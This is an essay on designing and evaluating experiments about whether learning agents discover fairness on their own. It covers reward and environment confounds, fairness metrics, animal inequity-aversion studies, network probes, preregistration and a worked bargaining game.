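In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues design environments to teach agents a moral value. In their test case, five agents gather apples for 500 steps, and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick an apple and inefficient agents in only 15%, so the latter depend on a donation box.

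An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each apple it donates. The designers then add an ethical reward. An agent that already has enough apples gets 0.7 for donating one and −1 for taking one from the box. They multiply this reward by a weight $w$, and a search program looks for the smallest weight at which agents learn the intended behaviour. Donating a surplus apple therefore changes the donor's reward by

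$$-1 + 0.7w$$

which is positive once $w$ is above about 1.43. The search settled on 2.5 for a group with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for a group with four. When separate agents then trained in the finished worlds, all five survived in 100% and 98% of episodes. With $w$ at zero, the figures were 10% and 66%.

The designers want their environments to work with any learning algorithm an outsider chooses. Someone could therefore download an environment that rewards generosity, train ordinary selfish learners in it, and sincerely report that generosity had emerged. The reward audit described earlier would miss the problem because it deletes everything except the game's own rewards, and here those include the reward for generosity. An auditor therefore has to read the environment's code as well as the training code, and ask why each reward exists.

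A simulated world can also build in a value without rewarding agents for following it. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) had 50 independent learners play a game in which a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 10. Five of the agents belonged to a minority group. Each agent could see whether its partner had a good or bad reputation and whether they were in the same group. A rule that the agents could not change assigned the reputations.

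Smit and Santos kept the payoffs and the learning method the same and changed only the rule for judging actions as good or bad. Under stern judging, it is good to help a good agent or refuse a bad one, and bad to do the opposite. This rule made the population both cooperative and fair, with the two groups earning similar amounts on average. In another version, stern judging applied only within groups, and between groups all help counted as good and all refusals as bad. That population could also become fair, but it often settled into cooperation that benefited only the majority. The agents' rewards did not include fairness, but whether the agents ended up fair depended largely on the moral code the experimenters had built in.

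### Reputations that agents work out for themselves

The obvious next step is to let the agents invent the code. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with groups of ten agents. The designers supplied quite a lot:

- Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every agent, starting at zero.
- Neighbours in a social network see each other's scores at every step.
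- Random pairing brings the same agents together repeatedly, and each remembers its last two encounters with a partner.
- Training pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions.

The agents had to work out how to change a score after an encounter, and whom to help given the scores. Nobody told them that a high score was good. Song and colleagues describe this as learning entirely from environmental rewards. That is true of the meaning of the scores, but the training objective also has a term that pushes agents towards their neighbours' opinions, though it doesn't specify what they should approve of.

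The agents learned to cooperate on several kinds of network. By comparison, selfish learners without scores ended up defecting in a fully connected network. Under the code that emerged in such a network, agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had recently defected against. This code was not an obvious copy of a human one, which is some evidence of invention, because the standard reputation rules in the literature mostly reward cooperation with cooperation.

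But the agents in the experiment learned to use a reputation system they were given; they didn't discover reputation themselves. Their behavior also looks driven by prudence rather than fairness. When Song and colleagues put one trained agent among scripted partners, it helped the unconditional cooperators slightly less than the others. It could exploit them a little, but treating them too badly would have damaged its reputation.

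### Enforcing a pointless rule

Agents that punish rule-breakers can look moral, especially when they give up time to do it. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful comparison.

Köster and colleagues compared three worlds in which eight agents collected berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every berry that agent ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it very hard to learn which berry was responsible. Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which normally took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. The first world had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry changed an agent's colour to the others, and anyone who hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third kept this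 rule and added a silly rule, which marked agents in the same way for eating a harmless berry.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They learned to avoid it with the useful rule, because punishment came soon after the offence. They avoided it even better when the silly rule was added, apparently because more offences gave them more practice at punishing. They also learned to avoid the harmless berry. In the middle of training, the group with the silly rule earned more in total than the group without it.

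The enforcers had no reason to care which rule an offender had broken, because under both rules they reacted to a colour, used the same beam and collected 15 points. Köster and colleagues state that they supplied the norms and did not show norms emerging. If agents in another experiment punish those who take more than an equal share, an experimenter could replace that offence with something pointless, such as walking on blue squares, and keep the mark and reward the same. Agents that enforce the pointless rule just as readily have learned to punish, but their punishing is not evidence about fairness.

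### Agents that arrive knowing about fairness

Human fairness can also enter through the agents' training data, as it does with language models, which often behave like people in bargaining games. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language-model agents playing the ultimatum game offered an average of 41 out of 100, within the usual human range. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that in multiple studies such models reject low offers unless prompted to act as purely rational maximisers. Either result could come from the training data.

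Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate remembered human behaviour from calculation of payoffs. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder that refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder maximising its points should refuse anything below 40, while one repeating human behaviour should refuse only offers below about a third of the total. The two explanations therefore predict different responses to offers between roughly 30 and 40. Models playing against themselves rarely made such offers, so Bin Tareaf gave the responders a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50, with twenty games at each.

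Only one of the twelve models put its threshold where the payoffs required. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Another model refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. It seems to have applied the human threshold to a game where it made no sense. Others moved their thresholds only part of the way, moved them in the wrong direction or never had one.

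This is a good test of whether a model follows payoffs or a remembered script, but it can't establish whether agents can discover fairness without human teaching. The model that passed was pursuing its own points, not fairness. Even if a model made fair offers in a game nobody had described, it could have learned to do so from other human writing. Testing more models trained on human writing doesn't solve this problem. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 38 games, but all 25 models learned from human writing. Answering the question would require a comparison group that had not learned from human writing.

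Human demonstrations cause the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that starts by imitating recorded human games may have copied human sharing before it earns any points.

Agents can also learn human fairness from their partners. In the tests described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), a designer decides how a background player should behave, trains it with rewards that produce that behaviour, and rejects it if it behaves differently. One background player in Cleanup cleans the river only while others are cleaning. An agent trained alongside it could learn to cooperate simply because the designer built reciprocity into its partner.

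Melting Pot avoids this by using the background players only in tests, but they still affect which behaviour scores well. In one test, three visitors join four players who clean regardless of what the others do. The visitors score highest by eating apples and never cleaning, so a high score there would suggest that they are not behaving fairly.

### Is fairness the lesson or the answer?

People who accept everything so far can still disagree about whether a world may reward fairness at all.

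A sceptic can argue that agents have been taught fairness whenever their world rewards it. On this view, a designer who arranges the apples so that sharing earns the most reward has chosen the result as surely as one who rewards sharing directly. Ethical environments make this argument hard to dismiss, because a search program can adjust a world until agents behave as the designer wants.

One argument for building in interdependence is that agents need a problem before they can find a solution. Agapiou and colleagues argue that if agents can resolve a dilemma "by inventing a concept of fairness and enforcing its associated norms", capable agents have a reason to do so. On this view, interdependence is the problem and fairness is one possible solution. Agents that never want the same thing and never need each other have nothing to be fair about, so an environment without interdependence can't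 test whether they discover fairness. A sceptic who says fairness isn't discovered if the environment makes it useful would also have to reject discoveries that most people accept. For example, the rules of chess make certain concepts useful, but AlphaZero still had to find them.

What separates a problem from a lesson is whether it has other solutions.

In the open version of Melting Pot's Harvest game, agents can preserve the apples only if everyone limits their harvest. In a closed version, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend, so private property can preserve them too. Agents that share in the open version may have had no good alternative, so sharing is much stronger evidence of fairness in the closed version, where they could have defended a room instead.

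This suggests that, as a working rule, the agents' world may make fairness useful but should not make it easier to find or more rewarding than rival solutions, such as dominance, territory, taking turns and excluding some agents altogether.

An experimenter can check whether the environment favors one solution before the main experiment by training a set of agents to carry out each solution, as Melting Pot's designers do with their background players. The experimenter then compares how long each solution takes to learn and how much each individual earns from it. Individual earnings matter because dominance may be bad for the group but excellent for the winner. If sharing earns each agent 100 points, the designer has left the choice fairly open when holding a territory earns 95, but has more or less made it for the agents when territory earns 10.

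The line won't satisfy a strict sceptic, who can object that agents still gain from being fair. It also depends on the experimenter thinking of the important rivals. But it gives both sides something they can measure.

### Applying the line to punishment and reputation

The punishing beam in the silly-rules experiment is unsuitable for testing whether agents discover fairness untaught, because agents gain from using it only against others that broke a rule the designers chose. If that rule had been "don't take more than your share", the designers would have been rewarding agents for enforcing fairness.

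A beam in another Melting Pot game is a better design. Sixteen players grow berries, and a hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for a while and deducts 10 points from its score. Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents can use this beam to punish or to compete for berries. An agent can fire it as easily to rob others as to enforce fairness, and gets no bonus either way.

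Reputation is easier to get wrong. *Information Bargaining* describes an evolutionary model from 2000 in which fair offers can evolve if proposers know which deals a responder has accepted in the past. Suppose a responder refuses 20 out of 100, and the next ten proposers see this and offer 40 instead of 20. The refusal costs the responder 20 points and earns it an extra 200. In this setup, a proposer that refuses to offer more than 20 gets no such benefit, because responders can't see its record.

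That arrangement fails the test because it pushes offers above the selfish minimum and gives stingy proposers no comparable advantage. The ultimatum experiment described earlier had a similar imbalance, and its fair offers disappeared when proposers could no longer see responders' thresholds. A more neutral world would show both sides' records or neither. If offers still settled near half when both sides could build a reputation for toughness, it would be harder to attribute the result to the designer's choices.

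### Worlds that "worked"

A world can pass every check and still mislead if the experimenter tried many others first. Suppose that agents with no tendency towards fairness still end up sharing equally in 5% of worlds, because of some accident of the layout or the growth rates. An experimenter who tries 20 worlds then has a good chance of finding at least one that seems to work:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

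Repeating the successful experiment with new seeds doesn't correct this, because the accident is part of the world. The result will replicate, even in other laboratories that download the same world.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report such a search. They tried six weights for each group and chose the lowest that produced ethical enough behaviour. In a study of emergent fairness, researchers might spend a few months adjusting apple growth and the penalty for firing a beam until the agents did something interesting, then describe only the final settings in the paper. They need not be dishonest to do this, since most of the adjusting feels like fixing bugs.

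One remedy is to remove the human features one at a time and train new agents after each change. When Song and colleagues did a version of this, cooperation fell significantly without the gossip module and never emerged without the module that updates scores from direct experience, so their result depended on both. The same method could show how much the pull towards neighbours' opinions contributed.

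Removing features one at a time can miss the effects of features that substitute for each other. If agents meet repeatedly and also have reputations, removing either feature may change little, because the other still deters bad behaviour. Testing every combination of the six features in the table would take 64 worlds. A smaller set of tests would use 14: the full world, a bare world, the full world minus each feature, and the bare world plus each feature. The bare world still needs something scarce to divide, because otherwise the agents have no fairness problem to solve.

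If removing a feature makes fairness disappear, fairness depended on that feature, but building the feature in didn't necessarily teach the agents fairness. A two-sided reputation system might be necessary for fairness and still allow agents to settle on any rival solution. The experimenter therefore has to compare the rival solutions as well as remove the feature.

The other remedy is to generate worlds at random instead of choosing them individually. The experimenter sets a range for each setting, such as how fast food grows, how many agents there are, how much an agent gives up to punish another, what each agent can see and whether agents can defend a territory. The experimenter then draws, say, 100 worlds at random from those ranges, runs them all and reports every result. "Agents shared equally in 12 of 100 worlds" is a less exciting claim than "fairness emerged", but it is much more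 useful to a reader, especially if the 12 worlds have something in common.

The experimenter has to publish the ranges before the first run. This need not cause much delay, since Bin Tareaf deposited an analysis plan with a public timestamp only about three hours before the experiments began. Pilot runs are fine as long as the experimenter reports them and keeps their worlds out of the final sample.

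Running every game in Melting Pot would be a reasonable substitute, since an experimenter couldn't then choose among them. But the games are not a random sample of possible worlds, because their designers chose them for the interesting social problems they raise. Ranges chosen by a single team can be biased in the same way, so it would help to have a second team set them, ideally one that expects the agents not to be fair.

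## Measuring fairness without mistaking equal outcomes for it

When agents pass every check so far and finish with similar earnings, the experimenter still has to turn those earnings into a claim about fairness, usually with a single number. A standard choice in simulated worlds comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and Hughes and colleagues used it again for Cleanup and Harvest. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income:

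$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is what agent $i$ earned over the episode and $N$ is the number of agents. The numerator adds up the earnings gap between every two agents, counting each pair twice.

Suppose five agents earn 20, 20, 5, 5 and 0. Four pairs have a gap of 15, two have a gap of 20, two have a gap of 5, and the other two have no gap. The gaps add up to 60 + 40 + 10 = 110, or 220 when each pair counts twice. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 50 = 500, so the score is 1 − 220/500 = 0.56.

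A score of 0.56 is hard to judge because the lowest possible score depends on group size. That minimum is $1/N$, which a group gets when one agent takes everything, so it is 0.2 for five agents and 0.5 for two. A pair in which one agent takes everything therefore scores almost as well as this group of five, which makes comparisons between groups of different sizes unreliable.

### Equal for the wrong reasons

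A group that strips its orchard bare and earns one apple each gets a perfect equality score of 1, the same as a group that earns a hundred each. If nobody earns anything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the programmer has to choose what score to assign. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which avoids the error but makes total failure count as perfect equality. Perolat and colleagues guard against mistaking shared failure for success by reporting three other measures alongside equality: total earnings, how late in the episode agents are still finding apples, and how much time they spend in the game rather than knocked out by a beam.

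None of those measures would show whether the agents ever interacted. Five agents in separate walled orchards with ten apples each would score well on all of them without having had a chance to treat each other badly.

The formula also works only if no agent finishes below zero, but agents can do so in games with a fining beam. If one of two agents earns 0 and the other −10, the score is 1.5, which is higher than the score of 1 for perfect equality.

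Even random behaviour can look fair. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had agents race repeatedly for a single prize. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points, several that arrive together get a small share each, and if all arrive together they get nothing. The agents do best by taking turns. One common measure of fairness divides the lowest number of wins for any agent by the highest, so 1 means all agents won equally often. Agents that moved at random scored 0.97 in pairs and 0.93 in groups of five.

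Trained agents earned nearly equal rewards but took turns less well than random agents. In groups of five, the lowest earner had 96% as many points as the highest. On a measure of turn-taking where perfect rotation scores 1, however, the trained agents scored 0.06 and random agents scored 0.24. A fairness score is therefore hard to interpret without the score that random agents get in the same game. Reward ratios can also hide exclusion, because Papadopoulos and colleagues calculated them only over agents that had won or earned something, which omits any agent that was shut out completely. The ratios do catch some failures. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when one of two learners came to win every time, the ratio of their rewards dropped to 0.49.

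### Equality is one rule among several

Suppose three agents have 60 apples to divide. They picked 30, 20 and 10, and they need 15, 15 and 30 to survive.

| Rule | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| In proportion to apples picked | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| According to need | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Another rule gives priority to whoever is worst off. It often agrees with equality, but not when three agents who each earn 20 could change how they work and earn 40, 30 and 21 instead. Every agent would gain, including the poorest, so the priority rule favours the change, but the equality score would fall from 1 to 0.86.

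People disagree about these rules, and each seems right in some cases. Equal shares suit a birthday cake, proportional shares suit wages, and shares based on need suit medical care. An experimenter who adopts the equality score has chosen one rule before the agents do anything. If agents discovered on their own that each should keep what it picks, they would score 0.78, and the paper would describe them as imperfectly fair. In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (2023), the primatologist Sarah Brosnan otherwise defends fairness-like behaviour in animals, but she argues that the human standard is typically socially determined and for most situations needs language to develop. If that is right, agents without language have no particular reason to arrive at our standard.

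Researchers can better measure fairness by using games in which different fairness rules imply different divisions, then reporting which rule, if any, fits the agents' divisions. Martin and colleagues did this with theories of bargaining in their study of unequal firms.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Having many measures creates a temptation, because they can disagree about the same data. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) reports the Gini coefficient next to the Jain index, which for earnings $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is

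$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_n x_n\right)^2}{N \sum_n x_n^2}$$

In that study the two agreed. For the five agents above and a second group with the same total, they don't:

| Measure | 20, 20, 5, 5, 0 | 32, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality score | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Jain index | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Poorest agent's earnings | 0 | 4.5 |

Depending on the measure, the groups are equally fair, the first is fairer, or the second is. Someone who calculates all three measures and reports the most flattering one can find an improvement in fairness whatever the data show.

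In Papadopoulos and colleagues' results, which groups were fairer depended on the measure. In one version with three agents, some groups remembered who had won the previous round and others did not. The groups without memory were fairer when judged by points (0.92 to 0.64), but those with memory were fairer when judged by wins (0.99 to 0.90). The study also used six measures of turn-taking. Trained agents did worse than random ones on all six at every group size, except that ten agents with memory beat chance by 5–7% on one measure. If the study had reported only that exception, the agents would have seemed to be learning to take turns.

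The experimenter should name one main measure of fairness before the first run and publish each agent's reward in every episode, so that readers who prefer another measure can calculate it themselves.

### Testing what the agents would do elsewhere

To find out whether agents are disposed to be fair even when it loses them points, the experimenter has to test whether their fairness carries over to situations that training didn't cover. With enough practice in a familiar situation, a learner rewarded only with its own points will drop any generosity that loses it points there. If it is still generous, either the generosity earns it points or the training was too short.

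One way to test whether an agent has learned fairness is to switch its role in the bargain. Suppose an agent has learned as a responder to refuse anything below 50 out of 100, and it then becomes the proposer, facing a responder that accepts any offer. If it offers 10, it was only holding out for itself. The agent needs some practice as a proposer first, but its practice partners will teach it what to offer. To control for this, the experimenter can give a second agent the same practice without the earlier experience as a responder, and count only the difference between the two agents' offers as evidence of what the first agent learned in that role.

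A harder test is to put the agents in an unfamiliar game. Agents that share apples, for example, might have to divide time at a charging station. Each agent should first practise the new game alone, so that it learns the controls but not how to treat others. The experimenter then switches learning off and puts two agents together. Their behaviour should be compared with that of selfish agents given the same solo practice, since agents may share simply because they are bad at taking.

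It is also revealing to let an agent pay to reduce an inequality that benefits it. An agent that objects to having less may just want more, but that can't explain giving up points while ahead. Suppose the agent can give up $c$ points to give its partner 1 point. This narrows the gap by $1 + c$. If the agent has guilt weight $\beta$ in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the trade is worth making while it stays ahead as long as

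$$c < \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

An agent with $\beta = 0.5$ will give up to 1 point, one with $\beta = 0.25$ will give up to a third of a point, and a selfish agent will give nothing. We can therefore measure how much an agent cares by raising the number of points required until it refuses, even if nobody put $\beta$ in its reward.

An agent could share because it fears retaliation, so its partner should be unable to retaliate, and the agent has to know this. Suppose agents that can fire a beam are red and harmless ones are grey. An agent that has met only red ones may share with a grey one because it assumes the grey one can fire too. If it keeps its distance from red agents but walks straight up to grey ones and still leaves them half the apples, fear is a poor explanation for the sharing.

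### Making help more expensive

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, built a full test from the idea of increasing what an agent must give up to act morally. Their example is a charity volunteer who may only be there to impress a date. To find out, you could send the date to work elsewhere, or lengthen the shifts, and see whether the volunteer stays. By their criteria, one agent behaves more morally than another if its moral behaviour is less sensitive to how much it must give up, while its morally neutral behaviour still responds to this. Without the second condition, an agent that never adjusts to anything would appear highly moral.

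The world has two agents. The tall one can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat both red and yellow fruit, but can't tell the colours apart. The short one sees the colours but can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs succeed only 30% of the time. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short one has tried and failed to pick, then dropping it for the short one to eat. The tall agent can feed itself without helping.

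Mao and colleagues put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, so the tall agent lost eating time whenever it crossed. In training, the desert was either 0 units wide or an odd number of units up to 15. The test used even widths from 0 to 20, with no further training. Every test width except 0 was new to the agents, and the largest were wider than any in training.

Three tall agents were trained with guilt weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, the 0.75 agent consistently helped more than the 0.5 agent. The 0.25 agent didn't help at all once the desert grew.

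The order of the results matches the order of the weights, which suggests that the test can detect differences in motivation. The match is not evidence that agents discover concern for others, because the designers wrote that concern into the reward. They also made it strong, since the guilt penalty applies again at every step, as it did in Cleanup and Harvest. If the short agent eats nothing, the penalties for one fruit add up to ten times its value before discounting, even at a weight of 0.25. The study also had no tall agent with a guilt weight of zero, so we can't tell how much an agent without guilt would have helped.

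Mao and colleagues didn't test the second criterion, so they decline to draw any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They suspect that if they removed the short agent, the tall ones wouldn't understand the difference and would carry on as before. A suitable neutral task might be carrying fruit across the same desert to a machine that rewards them for it. An agent that stopped delivering to the machine as the desert widened but kept feeding its partner would be much more interesting than any of the three so far.

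### What the monkeys were refusing

For two decades, animal researchers have asked whether an animal that turns down a bad deal objects to unfairness or just to the deal. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, Brosnan and de Waal (2003) had five female capuchin monkeys trade tokens for food. The monkeys traded readily when both members of a pair got cucumber. When the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other monkey often kept its token or rejected the cucumber.

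The rival explanation is disappointment. A monkey that can see a grape may want or expect it, so cucumber seems worse no matter who gets the grape. The monkeys had also refused more often when the grape went into an empty cage. Brosnan and de Waal replied to critics in 2004 that refusals rose over a session when a partner received the grapes but fell when the grapes were merely visible.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) examines the disagreement with a much larger sample. It combines the raw data from 23 studies in which animals could accept or refuse a reward, covering 302 animals from 18 species and 60,430 observations. The table converts its main results into odds ratios, where 1 means no effect on refusals.

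| Comparison | Odds of refusing multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

Only the middle result is statistically significant. The last row matters most for the argument because it suggests that when better food is visible, whether a partner gets it makes no measurable difference. However, Ritov and colleagues preregistered only the first comparison, and the intervals are consistent with a modest effect. Pooling 18 species could also hide an effect in one of them. The analysis excluded other kinds of test, including all the studies of dogs, which have often reported a reaction to inequity.

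Brosnan, defending the effect, had already argued that animals react only when they have to work for the food and their own reward is poor. Refusing means giving up food, so these experiments measure how much an animal will sacrifice, and may miss inequity that it notices but won't give up food over. Martínez, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees' responses to disadvantageous inequity in a group context*, found this pattern in 27 chimpanzees that could join in freely with the rest of their group. They reacted negatively to getting less when their own food was of low value, but rarely rejected anything better. Ritov and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that hunger and food quality should affect disappointment too, so they can't explain why the data fit disappointment better.

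In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) combined new trials with an earlier study's and found that nine bonobos had about three times higher odds of trading when their partner's food was no better than theirs. They then repeated an experiment in which chimpanzees had refused more often when a human handed out the food than when a machine did, whether or not a partner was there, which suggested that the chimpanzees were disappointed in the human. The six bonobos in the repeated experiment refused most when a machine gave a partner better food, which is hard to explain as disappointment in a person. But they did not refuse more when a human gave a partner better food, even though a human had also handed out the food in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this.

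On balance, the animal evidence for a dislike of inequality as such looks weak, at least in refusal tasks, with bonobos the most interesting exception. *Inequity aversion in dogs* also points out that a monkey that refuses cucumber while its partner eats a grape increases the inequality, whereas refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game leaves the players equal. In *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015) used a costly choice task to get closer to the tests used on people, and found no effect in capuchins.

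A study of artificial agents can easily copy the empty-cage control. If agents refuse 20 points when a partner gets 80, the experimenter should also test them when the 80 points go to nobody, and count only the additional refusals when there is a partner. Some refusals in the empty version wouldn't rule out a social motive. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment in which people rejected many unequal offers from a computer, but rejected more when the same offers came from a person.

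### Looking for fairness inside the network

The same rival explanations apply when researchers look for a concept of fairness inside an agent. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict some property, such as whether a division is equal, from the activity of the agent's network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the network contains that information, but the agent may still have learned nothing about fairness.

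Hughes and colleagues' agents could see everyone's running total. A probe might therefore recover the gap between those totals even from a network with random weights, because the input passes through it. The experimenter should run the same probe on untrained networks of the same design and count only the improvement from training.

Shuffling the labels tests the probe itself. The experimenter gives each episode the fairness label of another episode, retrains the probe and measures its accuracy. If 80% of the divisions are equal, a probe can score 80% by always predicting "equal", and the shuffled test will reveal this. It will also expose the common mistake of putting moments from one episode in both the training and test data, which lets the probe identify the episode instead of the division.

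Rival variables are harder to deal with. Suppose two agents always divide 10 points and the probe predicts how far ahead the first agent is. If the agent gets $x$, its lead is

$$x - (10 - x) = 2x - 10$$

If two agents always divide the same total, an agent's own reward determines its lead over the other, so no probe could tell whether a network represents the lead or only the reward. The total therefore has to vary. An agent with 5 points out of 10 has an equal share, while one with 5 out of 20 is far behind, and a network that tracks only its own reward will treat the two cases alike.

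Experimenters also need to control for expected punishment. If partners always refused unequal offers during training, a probe for inequality may be detecting that the agent expects a refusal. Experimenters can test the probe on equal offers that the partner is about to refuse and unequal offers that the partner has to accept. A probe that detects fairness should still classify these offers by how they are divided.

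Even then, the network may contain the information without using it. To check, the experimenter can shift the network's activity in the direction that the probe identified, so that an equal division registers as unequal, and see whether the agent's next offer changes. An equally large shift in a random direction shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the offer.

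## Putting together a clean experiment

An experimenter can know about every confound and still run a muddled experiment, for instance by choosing the measure after looking at the results. The safeguards have to go in a fixed order:

1. Write down the claim, the main measure, the number of runs and the result that each hypothesis predicts. Deposit the document with a public timestamp before the main runs begin.
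2. Reward each agent only with the points it earns in the game. Publish everything that affects its training, not just the reward function.
3. Give each agent its own network, its own store of experience and its own random numbers.
4. Give the players unequal outside options and unequal productivity, and vary the two independently. Use several menus of offers with different middles.
5. Publish a range for every setting of the simulated world and the learning program, draw each run's settings at random from those ranges, and report all the runs.
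6. Check that the agents can learn the game at all. A proposer facing a program that accepts every offer should soon learn to keep almost everything.
7. Train the agents, switch learning off, and test them with payoffs, partners and games that they did not meet in training.

The written plan also needs a rule for discarding runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises researchers to set such rules in advance, never to exclude a run because of its main result, and to report how many they excluded. Researchers can discard a run if the program crashes, but they must keep one in which the agents never agree, because that is one of the possible results.

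*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes the case for writing all this down. The paper is about language models, but its argument applies just as well to agents that learn from scratch. Another run takes little time and money, so researchers can try hundreds of versions and report one. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing which combinations to show. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because others can repeat only the version the researcher kept.

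Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions they tried. It also lets them plan an experiment in stages, as long as they set the rule for moving between stages in advance. In a bargaining experiment, the rule might be "if fewer than 90% of offers lead to a deal in the pilot, double the length of training". A dishonest researcher can still explore first and register the version that worked best, as Vaccaro admits, but would then have to lie about the pilots.

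### Dividing 100 units

Suppose agent A produced 30 units, agent B produced 70, and all 100 go into a common pot. One of them makes a single offer for dividing the pot, and the other accepts or refuses it. If the offer is refused, A gets 20 and B gets nothing. Both can see how much each produced, what each would get under the offer, and what each would get if it is refused.

Each run trains ten agents. Every game picks two of them at random, makes one A and the other B, and chooses which one proposes. Changing partners matters because a responder that always met the same proposer could refuse low offers to teach it to offer more. With ten agents, most of the benefit of teaching a proposer goes to the other agents.

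The hypotheses predict these shares for A:

| Hypothesis | A proposes | B proposes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| In proportion to contribution | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Nash bargaining | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Selfish play with a single offer | Near 100 | Near 20 | Near 60 |

A selfish A needs to leave B only slightly more than nothing, while a selfish B has to give A slightly more than the 20 it could get by refusing. These two very unequal divisions average 60, the same as Nash bargaining, and the match is not a coincidence. With outside options $d_A$ and $d_B$, A gets about $100 - d_B$ when it proposes and $d_A$ when it responds, and the average of those is

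$$\frac{100 - d_B + d_A}{2} = 50 + \frac{d_A - d_B}{2}$$

which is the formula for the Nash split. A study that reports only A's average share therefore can't tell a negotiated compromise from each side grabbing what it can. It has to report the results separately for each proposer.

Which selfish prediction applies depends on the bargaining procedure. Suppose that a player who refuses can make a counteroffer, but that after each refusal there is a 5% chance that bargaining ends and A gets its 20. Let $x$ be A's share when A proposes and $y$ its share when B proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other accept, so

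$$100 - x = 0.95\,(100 - y), \qquad y = 0.95x + 0.05 \times 20$$

The solution is about 61 for $x$ and 59 for $y$. This is an example of the general result in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that, as players become more patient, the first mover's advantage disappears and the split approaches Nash's. Allowing counteroffers thus moves the selfish prediction from nearly 100 and 20 to 61 and 59, but leaves the predictions of 50 and 30 unchanged. The experiment should run both procedures, because agents that care about equal shares have no reason to divide differently when the procedure changes.

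A result of 60 is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because selfish bargaining predicts it too. It therefore isn't evidence that the agents care about fairness, although a person might call it fair, since each player gains 40 over its outside option. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes two rivals to Nash's solution that also give A 60 here. One equalises the players' gains as fractions of the most each could gain, and the other makes the smaller gain as large as possible.

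The prediction of 60 also assumes that the agents learn from raw points. Engineers sometimes compress large rewards to make training more stable. If B learned from the square root of its points, the Nash solution would maximise $(x-20)\sqrt{100-x}$, and A's share would rise to about 73. The game's payoffs would be the same, but the experimenter would have made B averse to risk, which weakens it in bargaining.

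The agents should train on many other payoffs and encounter this exact case only in the test. The other payoffs also make it easier to separate the hypotheses, because changing A's outside option shifts only the Nash and selfish predictions, and changing A's contribution shifts only the proportional one.

### Moving the middle of the menu

Three menus of seven divisions are enough to detect a preference for the middle option:

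| Middle option | Shares that A can receive, as a percentage of the total |
|---|---|
| 40 | 22, 30, 35, **40**, 50, 60, 98 |
| 50 | 22, 30, 40, **50**, 60, 80, 98 |
| 60 | 22, 30, 50, **60**, 70, 80, 98 |

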